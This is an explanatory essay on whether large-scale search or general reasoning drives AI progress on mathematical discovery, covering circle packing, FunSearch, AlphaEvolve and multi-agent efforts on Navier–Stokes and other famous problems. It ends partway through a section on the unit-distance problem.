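# Does large-scale search or general reasoning drive AI progress on discovery tasks?

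## Discovery tasks and the ways to spend compute on them

A discovery task is one whose answer nobody knows beforehand, such as settling an open conjecture in mathematics, finding a better bound on some quantity, or designing an algorithm faster than any in use. Most tests of artificial intelligence, even very hard benchmarks, instead grade a system by comparing its answers with an answer key. When several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the organisers already had the answers. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* points out, this did not show that the models could do research.

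In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this perhaps the first major mathematical result from a machine. Erdős left hundreds of questions that are easy to state and hard to settle, and these "Erdős problems" have become a popular target for AI systems. People who follow the field disagree about whether such results come from the amount of computation that companies now use on each problem or from models becoming better at solving problems.

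These systems are built around a language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Companies also bill for a model's work by the token. Training compute is used once, to produce the model. Test-time compute is what the finished model uses while working on a particular problem, and it is counted separately for each problem. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before answering, so a single reply can use a lot of test-time compute. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so that it can run code, read the output and continue. The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, memory, control loop and any search procedure.

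Discovery tasks have no answer key, so they rely on a checker, a program or procedure that accepts, rejects or scores candidate answers. The usual checker for proofs is Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Lean is stricter than human readers. Burtsev and colleagues recount that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, used it to check an argument from one of his published papers and found a gap. For other tasks, arithmetic is enough to check an answer.

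### Twenty-six circles in a square

Take a square with sides of length 1 and put 26 circles inside it. The circles may differ in size, and they may touch but not overlap. The aim is to make their radii add up to as much as possible. Write (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the centre of circle i and rᵢ for its radius. A packing is valid if every circle stays within the walls,

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ,

and if every pair of circles keeps its distance,

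(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

An answer is a list of 78 numbers. The checker tests whether each of the 26 circles stays within the walls and whether any of the 325 pairs overlap, then adds up the radii. This takes a computer very little time.

Finding the best list is harder. According to *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), proofs of optimality for this kind of packing exist only for some trivial cases. In all other cases, a result can only be called the best known. Packomania, a website that tracks these records, listed 2.635983 for 26 circles in October 2026. AlphaEvolve, the search system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, had reached 2.63586, so the two results differ only from the fourth decimal place on.

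How hard a record is to beat also depends on how much people have already searched. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packings of 101 to 114 circles, for $28. Packomania had only begun adding results for sizes above 100 the month before, and by October only two of the ten records still stood.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

Suppose someone has $20 to spend on a language model for this task. Models are bad at writing out 78 good numbers directly, so people usually ask one for a short program that computes them.

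One option is plain sampling, which means asking for many programs independently, running them all and keeping the best. Its main advantage is that all the requests can go out at once, but no answer can build on another. Another option is evolutionary search, which puts a strong program from earlier rounds back into the prompt, asks for a modified version, keeps the improvements and repeats. The third option is to give the whole budget to one reasoning agent, which works through the problem in a single long chain, keeps its own notes and chooses what to try next.

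Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, treat plain sampling and step-by-step modification as two ways to divide the same budget. They split C model calls into T rounds of N candidates each, so C = T × N. With T = 1, the model generates all the candidates in parallel, which is plain sampling. With T = C, it generates one candidate per round, each time trying to improve on the best program so far. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 512 calls and measured scores against a reference of 2.635. Plain sampling averaged 98.9% of the reference and the best split averaged 99.9%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the figures were 92.6% and 98.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant in their test.

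Other groups have run the comparison with stronger models. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) gave each method a budget of $20. Besides plain sampling, it tested an intermediate method in which the model sees a random handful of earlier programs that ran, not selected by score, before writing each new batch. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single persistent agent with an evolutionary system, AdaEvolve, using the same model for both. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same comparison between OpenAI's coding agent Codex and an open evolutionary system called OpenEvolve.

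| How the budget went | System and model | Limit | Sum of radii | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.632 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Batches that see earlier programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $20 | 2.63590 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Evolutionary search | ShinkaEvolve, Gemini 2.5 models | $20 | 2.63598 | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Evolutionary search | AdaEvolve, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 checks | 2.630 | Li and colleagues |
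| One persistent agent | ReASearch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 checks | 2.636 | Li and colleagues |
| Evolutionary search | OpenEvolve, GPT-5.4 | 100 rounds | 2.6341 | Zhang and colleagues |
| One persistent agent | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 100 rounds | 2.6359 | Zhang and colleagues |

These numbers support only limited conclusions. Plain sampling, the worst of the three at $20, still got within 0.2% of the record. The agents beat the evolutionary systems in the lower rows, but when Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.7, the advantage nearly disappeared: the agent scored 2.6305 and OpenEvolve scored 2.6303.

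The studies also limit different things. Only Gideoni and colleagues held spending equal. Li and colleagues capped the number of official checks, but their agent could run its own Python in between, which makes the cap rather loose on a task whose checker is a few lines of arithmetic that the agent can reproduce. A cap on rounds is looser still. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Codex reached a score of 2.6359 in its third round at an average of $0.82 a round, or about $2.50 in total. HyperAgents, a self-modifying system that also used GPT-5.4, needed 47 rounds at $3.19 a round, or about $150, to reach the same score.

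### Why the two sides overlap

Searching and reasoning look like rivals in a table. They are much harder to separate in the logs of what the systems did.

Xing and colleagues read the programs that Qwen3-8B wrote over ten runs of step-by-step modification. Some programs laid the circles out in rows by hand and gave each a fixed radius, and these scored at most about 0.89 of the reference. Others used the rows as a starting point for a numerical optimiser, which adjusts all the positions and radii together, and these reached about 1.0. In one run, the model first used an optimiser in round 13, and the score reached 0.998 by round 24. In another, the model kept rewriting its rows for 437 rounds without getting past 0.82, then first called an optimiser in round 438 and scored 0.98.

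That result depended on both search and reasoning, because the loop kept sampling until the model produced a good idea. Some models produce good ideas sooner than others. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares three models on circle packing. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, mostly kept adjusting its templates, while GPT-OSS-20B was the first to treat the task consistently as an optimisation problem. Evolutionary search with a weak model can use its whole budget refining the wrong kind of program.

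A chain of reasoning is also a form of search, because it tries ideas and drops them, but no outside program controls it. The agent that Li and colleagues built re-tested promising gains before accepting them, went back to an earlier version after a dead end, and consulted a file of lessons from its own failures. These steps were not programmed as a fixed procedure, although the agent's prompt included guidance for each type of task.

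Agents also stop early. On a different task, speeding up a small program, Zhang and colleagues found that Codex reached its best result, 1,667 machine cycles, in round 4. The same model reduced that to 1,138 in a harness that kept it going for 100 rounds and revised its instructions along the way.

The labels "search" and "reasoning" do not divide the systems cleanly, so it is more useful to ask whether a gain came from more candidates or from better ones. In the stuck run above, 437 rounds of more candidates produced a smaller gain than the optimiser would have produced in a single step at the start.

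But better candidates don't always come from a better model. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing mentions that an optimiser from the SciPy software library can set the radii. Gideoni and colleagues found that the system reached its best published score in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a bare description of the problem. The model and search procedure were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from whoever wrote the prompt.

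It also matters whether the method was built for this problem or carried over from others. AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve ran a separate search for each number of circles. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents instead wrote packing programs while working only with odd numbers of circles, from 27 to 99. The programs were then tested on even numbers, with 60 seconds of processor time for each. The best program matched the records at 26 and 32 circles and beat AlphaEvolve's packings at both.

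That is real carry-over, but only from some circle packings to others. A trick can fail on a problem similar to the one it came from. Xing and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B place 16 points so that the smallest and largest distances between them were as similar as possible. Programs that called an optimiser scored 0.14 lower on average than those that did not, because a simple formula with two concentric rings did better. A system with general reasoning, meaning problem-solving ability learned in training and applied to new problems without a procedure built for them, would have to work out whether the trick suited the new problem.

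A general method does not have to involve a language model either. Berthold and colleagues wrote the packing problem as equations and gave it to two unmodified, off-the-shelf optimisation programs. For 32 circles, they got 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794.

### The Bitter Lesson

Both camps cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. He reasoned that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually performs better.

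In chess, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton says that in each case the built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped producing gains and eventually held back further progress. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

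Both sides can cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson," which favors search and learning because they scale with compute. Those who credit search can point to its chess example, and to the fact that a loop with a checker can use as much test-time compute as it is given. Those who credit reasoning can point to learning, since reasoning models are a product of learning at scale, and to the closing lines, where Sutton asks for agents that "can discover like we can" instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered. The essay does not settle the argument, because it does not say how to divide a budget between search and learning, and its Go example needed both. It does give a reason to be wary of results that depend on a helpful hint in the prompt.

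There are three views of why AI systems make discoveries. The search view is that they can generate huge numbers of candidates while a checker rejects the bad ones, an approach known as generate-and-filter search. The reasoning view is that models acquire a general ability in training that they can apply to problems nobody prepared them for. The third view is that most of the credit belongs to checks that take little compute and to the people who choose the problems and put them in a form a machine can work on, after which quite different methods can succeed.

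Forecasters care because these views predict different things. If spending drives progress, progress slows when spending does, and further gains come only from cheaper computation. If reasoning drives it, one better model helps with every problem, even for users with small budgets, though someone still has to pay to train it. If quick, easy checking matters most, progress could stay fast in mathematics but stall in fields where testing an answer takes a year of laboratory work.

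## The case that large-scale search drives progress

If the search view is right, whoever can generate and test more candidates finds more. The researchers who built the best-known generate-and-filter systems describe their own work as search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues write in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), "At its core, AlphaEvolve is a sophisticated search algorithm." In his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, calls AlphaEvolve a variant of traditional optimisation tools, which look for the input with the highest score.

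Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) suspected that FunSearch's language model made little use of context about the problem. They saw it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas". If they were right, FunSearch's results came mostly from the search loop around the model.

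### The FunSearch loop

FunSearch became known for its results on cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in n dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, that has no three points on a line, where lines may run off one edge and come back on the opposite one. The task is to find the largest cap set. For n = 2 there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and the team estimated the size of the search space at around 3 to the power 1,600. A computer can check a single set almost instantly, but it can't try them all.

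The team did not ask the model for points. They wrote a short program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that does not complete a line. The model could change only the rule that assigns priorities, and the starting rule gave every point the same one. The loop then went like this:

1. The system takes two earlier priority rules from its archive, labels the worse one "v0" and the better one "v1", and puts them in a prompt that ends with an empty "v2".
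2. The language model fills in v2. The team used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and chose speed over quality because they needed so many samples.
3. A checker runs the new rule, builds the set and counts its points. It discards rules that crash, take too long or produce an invalid set.
4. Rules that pass go into the archive with their scores. The archive consists of several separate populations, or islands, which develop independently so that one early success cannot take over the whole search.
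5. For the next prompt, the system picks an island at random and draws two rules from it, favouring high scores and short programs.
6. Every four hours it deletes the rules on the worse half of the islands and restarts each of those islands from the best rule on a surviving one.

Step 5 decides how greedy the search is. Within an island, the system groups rules that have identical scores on every test, and draws group i with probability

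Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. A high T makes the draw nearly even, and a low T gives almost every draw to the leaders. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and then resets it, so each island alternates between trying odd ideas and polishing good ones.

FunSearch drew about a million samples, using 15 samplers to write programs and 150 processors to check them. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, which is a good argument for running many searches. If each run has a 4 in 140 chance of success, 10 runs give a 25% chance of finding the set at least once, and 50 runs give a 77% chance. The choice of model seemed to matter less, provided the model had been trained on enough code.

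The evidence is less clear for a related problem, the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension rises. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically in groups of three, and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had narrowed the search.

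Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wrote that a problem suits their method only if it has a fast checker, a score that shows partial progress, and a piece of the program that the model can work on in isolation. They put theorem proving outside the method's scope because it is unclear how to score an incomplete proof.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) keeps the same basic loop. The user supplies a scoring function, a starting program with marked blocks that the system may edit, and any useful background. The system draws a parent program from its archive, along with a few others for inspiration, and shows them and their scores to a model. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the new program through a series of increasingly hard tests and stores it.

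AlphaEvolve can rework a whole file of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro to occasionally supply better ones. It needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions.

That drop is a problem for the view that the number of samples drives progress, since better models and richer prompts seem to have replaced most of them. But the drop is only in calls to the model. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that themselves search for an answer within a fixed time, say 1,000 seconds, starting from the best answer so far. Georgiev and colleagues note that one slow call to the model can therefore start a search that tries millions of candidates with little compute.

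Rough arithmetic suggests that the search moved from the model, which generates programs, to the checker, which tests them. FunSearch required each check to take at most 20 minutes on one processor, so a million samples could use up to about 330,000 processor-hours. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, the system can spend around 100 compute-hours testing each new program, or 300,000 for 3,000 programs. Both totals are upper limits, and most runs must have used far less.

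The best-known result is in matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers the schoolbook way takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The same method can be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, and then to blocks within those blocks, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix. The work for an n × n matrix then grows like n to the power 2.792 (the base-4 logarithm of 48) instead of 2.807.

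Novikov and colleagues ran each candidate program from many random starting points, and scored it on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the fraction of starts that reached that number. The search could therefore favour better programs even when the lowest number did not change. The winning program was 15 successive edits away from a standard optimiser.

Other methods have much smaller exponents than Strassen's, though only in theory. Mathematicians call the smallest possible exponent ω, and *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for better upper bounds on it. AlphaEvolve edits a program that takes about five hours on a graphics processor to produce one bound, so testing its edits takes up nearly all the time. The researchers then recompute the final bound in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

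Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counted thirteen mathematical successes for AlphaEvolve and four for FunSearch. Many of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one. The previous record was 592. On a problem Erdős posed about overlapping sets, it lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

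The developers tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time. On both tasks they tried, results got worse at the same compute when the model always saw the original program, so that no candidate could build on another. Whether this advantage over plain sampling holds on other tasks is disputed. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when the system used only a small model. Both building on earlier candidates and the choice of model therefore mattered in these tests, but three runs per setting are too few to compare their contributions with much confidence.

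### Sixty-seven problems

The broadest test came in November 2025, when Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Wagner, a co-author, put the number of improvements at about 20 in *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems*. Georgiev and colleagues also document the failures, including problems where AlphaEvolve did not match published results.

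The short setup time, up to a few hours per problem on average, may be a better argument for search than the records themselves. No single record in the paper would shock a specialist, and Georgiev and colleagues say experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of them. But one team ran the same search loop on dozens of problems without needing an expert to supervise each one.

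Some users have had a harder time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules before the system produced valid solutions. The difference probably depends on the kind of problem, since what to score is clear from the start in circle packing but has to be worked out when a scientist's aim is vaguer.

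Georgiev and colleagues ran two experiments on the effects of sample count and model quality. Both used AlphaEvolve on an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, where candidates can be tested quickly. In one, they varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. Runs with more threads beat the published record sooner but used more model calls in total, so they cost more.

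In the other, they compared a strong model with a cheap one, which cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, it was still about 7 to 15 times cheaper overall, and beating the record cost a few dollars in total.

The search view predicts this result, but it did not carry over to the harder problem of finding small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. The researchers also saw runs with only strong models do worse than runs with a few cheap calls mixed in, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

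On the same problem, a one-sentence hint improved AlphaEvolve's results more than extra search had. For some grids of q² points, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without that information, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q near 10,000, and ignoring constants, that is roughly 100,000 points against a million. The researchers then reran the experiment and told the system that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it. It immediately began finding sets of nearly that quality, and eventually matched the known size in several ways.

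Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the subject. They think it excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. AlphaEvolve also doesn't prove that its constructions work. For one family of point sets in three dimensions, DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think supplied the proof, and AlphaProof, a specialised prover, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

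### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The largest effort with published figures sought a proof, the kind of target that FunSearch's developers had ruled out for their own method. The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit somewhere within a finite time, which is called blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a version in Lean, that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

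According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had settled two Millennium problems. It had been training a new model since 28 August, and it set cooperating agents running on that model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and exchanged messages within their group. Staff gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that ask for a proof of smoothness, and gave others the versions that ask for a counterexample.

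Staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. That persuaded OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so it moved agents off the other Millennium problems and put the Euler proof in their prompts. It later switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

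After a while, staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and gave them to the agents as new prompts. A group that had received such a prompt, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

This is much like FunSearch's islands, where separate populations explore on their own and the system periodically abandons the weak ones and spreads the best material around. Here, people did the selecting instead of a formula. They decided that the Euler result was a good sign and chose where to send the agents next.

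The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. The Navier–Stokes work averaged around 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents and about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, for every message sent. Such long stretches of private work fit the description "generate and filter" poorly, even if the effort as a whole was an enormous search.

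OpenAI has not published the cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", and Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, estimated several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. An estimate from public prices gives a similar figure. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

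This estimate is for a different model, since the one OpenAI used is not on sale. It leaves out the work on the Lean version and the input tokens that agents use whenever they read a file or each other's messages. But a company running its own model presumably pays less than the list price. The $15 million figure covers the whole effort, including the problems that OpenAI abandoned.

The jump from Euler to Navier–Stokes is the best evidence for scale, though how much credit scale deserves is hard to say. The Navier–Stokes agents ran for up to 880,000 agent-hours, about 176 times the roughly 5,000 that Euler took, and OpenAI evidently thought the harder problem needed that many. But OpenAI also gives the "step change" in its new model as one of its two reasons for attempting the problem, and it describes no run of the same size with an older model, so outsiders can't tell whether 10,000 agents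 on GPT-6 Astra would have found the proof, or whether 1,000 on the new model would have.

The rumour may also have mattered. AlphaEvolve did far better on Nikodym sets once it was given the size that was possible, and OpenAI's staff started work believing that someone had just solved problems of this class. Willison wonders whether news that a solution exists is now enough to make others spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

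### Two mathematicians on neighbouring equations

The people behind the rumour were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was working with him in his spare time. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they had published blowup results for three simpler systems related to Navier–Stokes, including the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They used Claude and Codex, running Codex mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes Buckmaster's view that the significant thing was that a mathematician and a language model "can now do all this work in a month". Willison notes, however, that the pair had already worked on the problem for almost a year before their breakthrough on 15 August. By 22 August, Lean had verified the Euler proof.

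Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took this approach because it had heard about the pair's unpublished work, and whether drafts the pair had put into Codex helped train its model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's theorem. Zero counts as a smooth force, so a proof of blowup without a force also answers the question for forced fluids. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes a 79-page paper whose proof depends partly on a numerical certificate, while OpenAI describes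 its proof as analytical.

| Blowup result (2026) | Who | Disclosed effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, no outside force | OpenAI, September | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | OpenAI |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | OpenAI, September | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours, 130 billion output tokens | OpenAI |
| Euler with a smooth outside force, and two related systems | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September | Two people, almost a year; no compute figure | Willison |
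| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | 79-page paper; no compute figure | Hindustan Times |

Reading the table as two people with laptops against a data centre is partly fair for the September results, since the pair got most of the way to a Millennium problem with models that anyone could pay for. Compute clearly saved OpenAI time. It had a Navier–Stokes proof within four days of starting, and the pair published theirs about eleven weeks later.

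Beyond that, the comparison is less reliable. The theorems are different, and nobody knows how much harder one is than another for a machine. The models differ too. OpenAI's was more capable than anything on the market, and by November the pair had had two months in which better models appeared and they could read OpenAI's proofs. Buckmaster is also an expert in these equations, and a token count doesn't include his contribution. Finally, the pair's compute is unknown, so the comparison has no figure for their side.

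Both teams started from much the same place, which makes the contrast between them even less informative. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, using techniques Martínez-Zoroa introduced in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. The strategy combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a solution that blows up. In the two mathematicians' work, the combined outside force was rough, but the prize question requires a smooth one. OpenAI says that its proof and the other team's differ significantly, but both closed that gap. People had already done the wide search for a route that might work before either team spent anything on tokens.

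### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude, on the day he and Buckmaster published their Navier–Stokes paper. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations from the Lean community certified it a day later.

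Alpöge's letter about the proof, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reads more like an account of a collaboration than of a search through many candidates. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the right full-scale version of that setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied steps he had not expected, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. His timeline starts with an OpenAI result of 6 October, a partial step towards the hypothesis, and ends 41 days later, on 16 November.

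None of this shows how much compute the proof took. Press accounts don't give the number of tokens or agents, or the cost, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. At a guess of 15 tokens a line, the proof's 17 million lines come to about 250 million tokens, roughly 1/500 of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. But the proof's length is a poor measure of compute because it excludes discarded attempts, which usually account for most of the compute in a search.

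## The case that general reasoning drives progress

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve cannot start until someone writes a program that scores candidates. People who credit general reasoning point to results that a model produced without a scoring program or a search loop. When OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture, it said the proof came from "a new general-purpose reasoning model". The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built it to search through proof strategies or aimed it at that problem.

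People who hold this view think models carry over working habits from training, such as trying a small case first, borrowing a technique from another field, or rechecking a doubtful step. If that is right, one model should make discoveries in many fields with almost no change to its setup, and a better model should make more of them for the same money.

On this view, test-time compute still matters because a general model can use extra compute on any problem. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher whom Willison quotes, credited a 2025 success to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling".

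### Training by trial and reward

A language model first learns to predict text. That gives it facts, techniques and the style of a proof, but it doesn't make the model good at reaching correct answers. Reinforcement learning adds a second stage. The trainers give the model a problem with a checkable answer, have it write several complete solutions, mark each one, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like the successful ones. In the simplest version, the adjustment after n solutions y₁, …, yₙ to a problem x is

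Δθ = η · (1/n) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x).

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, η is a small step size, p(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes solution yᵢ, rᵢ is that solution's score (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and b is the average score. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that would make the solution more likely.

If the model writes eight solutions and two are right, b is 0.25. Training then makes each right solution more likely, with weight 0.75, and each wrong one less likely, with weight 0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Trainers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

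In this version, the mark applies to the whole solution rather than to individual steps, so it covers any passage where the model tests its formula on a small case. A trick for one type of integral is reinforced only when such integrals come up, while the habit of testing a small case helps in algebra, geometry and programming, and is reinforced in all three. With enough variety, training should favour the habit over the trick. This is an argument rather than a measured result, and outsiders can't test it directly because companies keep the training recipes of their strongest models private.

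Mathematics suits this kind of training because answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

The most direct evidence that training produces research ability comes from First Proof, a test that mathematicians built from ten research problems. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, tried it on a model that was still being trained, with an emphasis on rigour. The model could already solve two of the problems, and by OpenAI's own assessment it solved at least three more as training continued. Because the problems stayed the same while the model changed, the gain suggests that training helped. But part of it may have come from extra attempts, since staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry and each new version tried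 the problems again.

### Gold at the Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning on formal proofs, then searched for proofs in Lean. It took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

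A year later, OpenAI's model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, within the same two sessions and without tools or internet access. It solved five problems and failed on the sixth. A discussion in the Lean Community's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) reports that three former medallists graded the proofs and that the score was 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind's Deep Think reached the same score, also in prose.

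Lean checked the validity of AlphaProof's reasoning at every step. The 2025 models had learned to work without a formal checker and had to judge their reasoning themselves. It is unclear whether they also used less compute. A contributor to the Lean Community (2025) forum noted that OpenAI reported how long its model worked but not how many tokens it used, and that a company can run many copies of a model in parallel for four and a half hours.

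### The unit-distance problem

The conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026 concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. Two grid points that differ by a steps across and b steps up are √(a² + b²) apart, and some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. At distance √1105 it has 32. Shrinking the grid until such a distance equals 1 makes all those pairs count. With well-chosen distances, the total grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, where the C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most specialists agreed.

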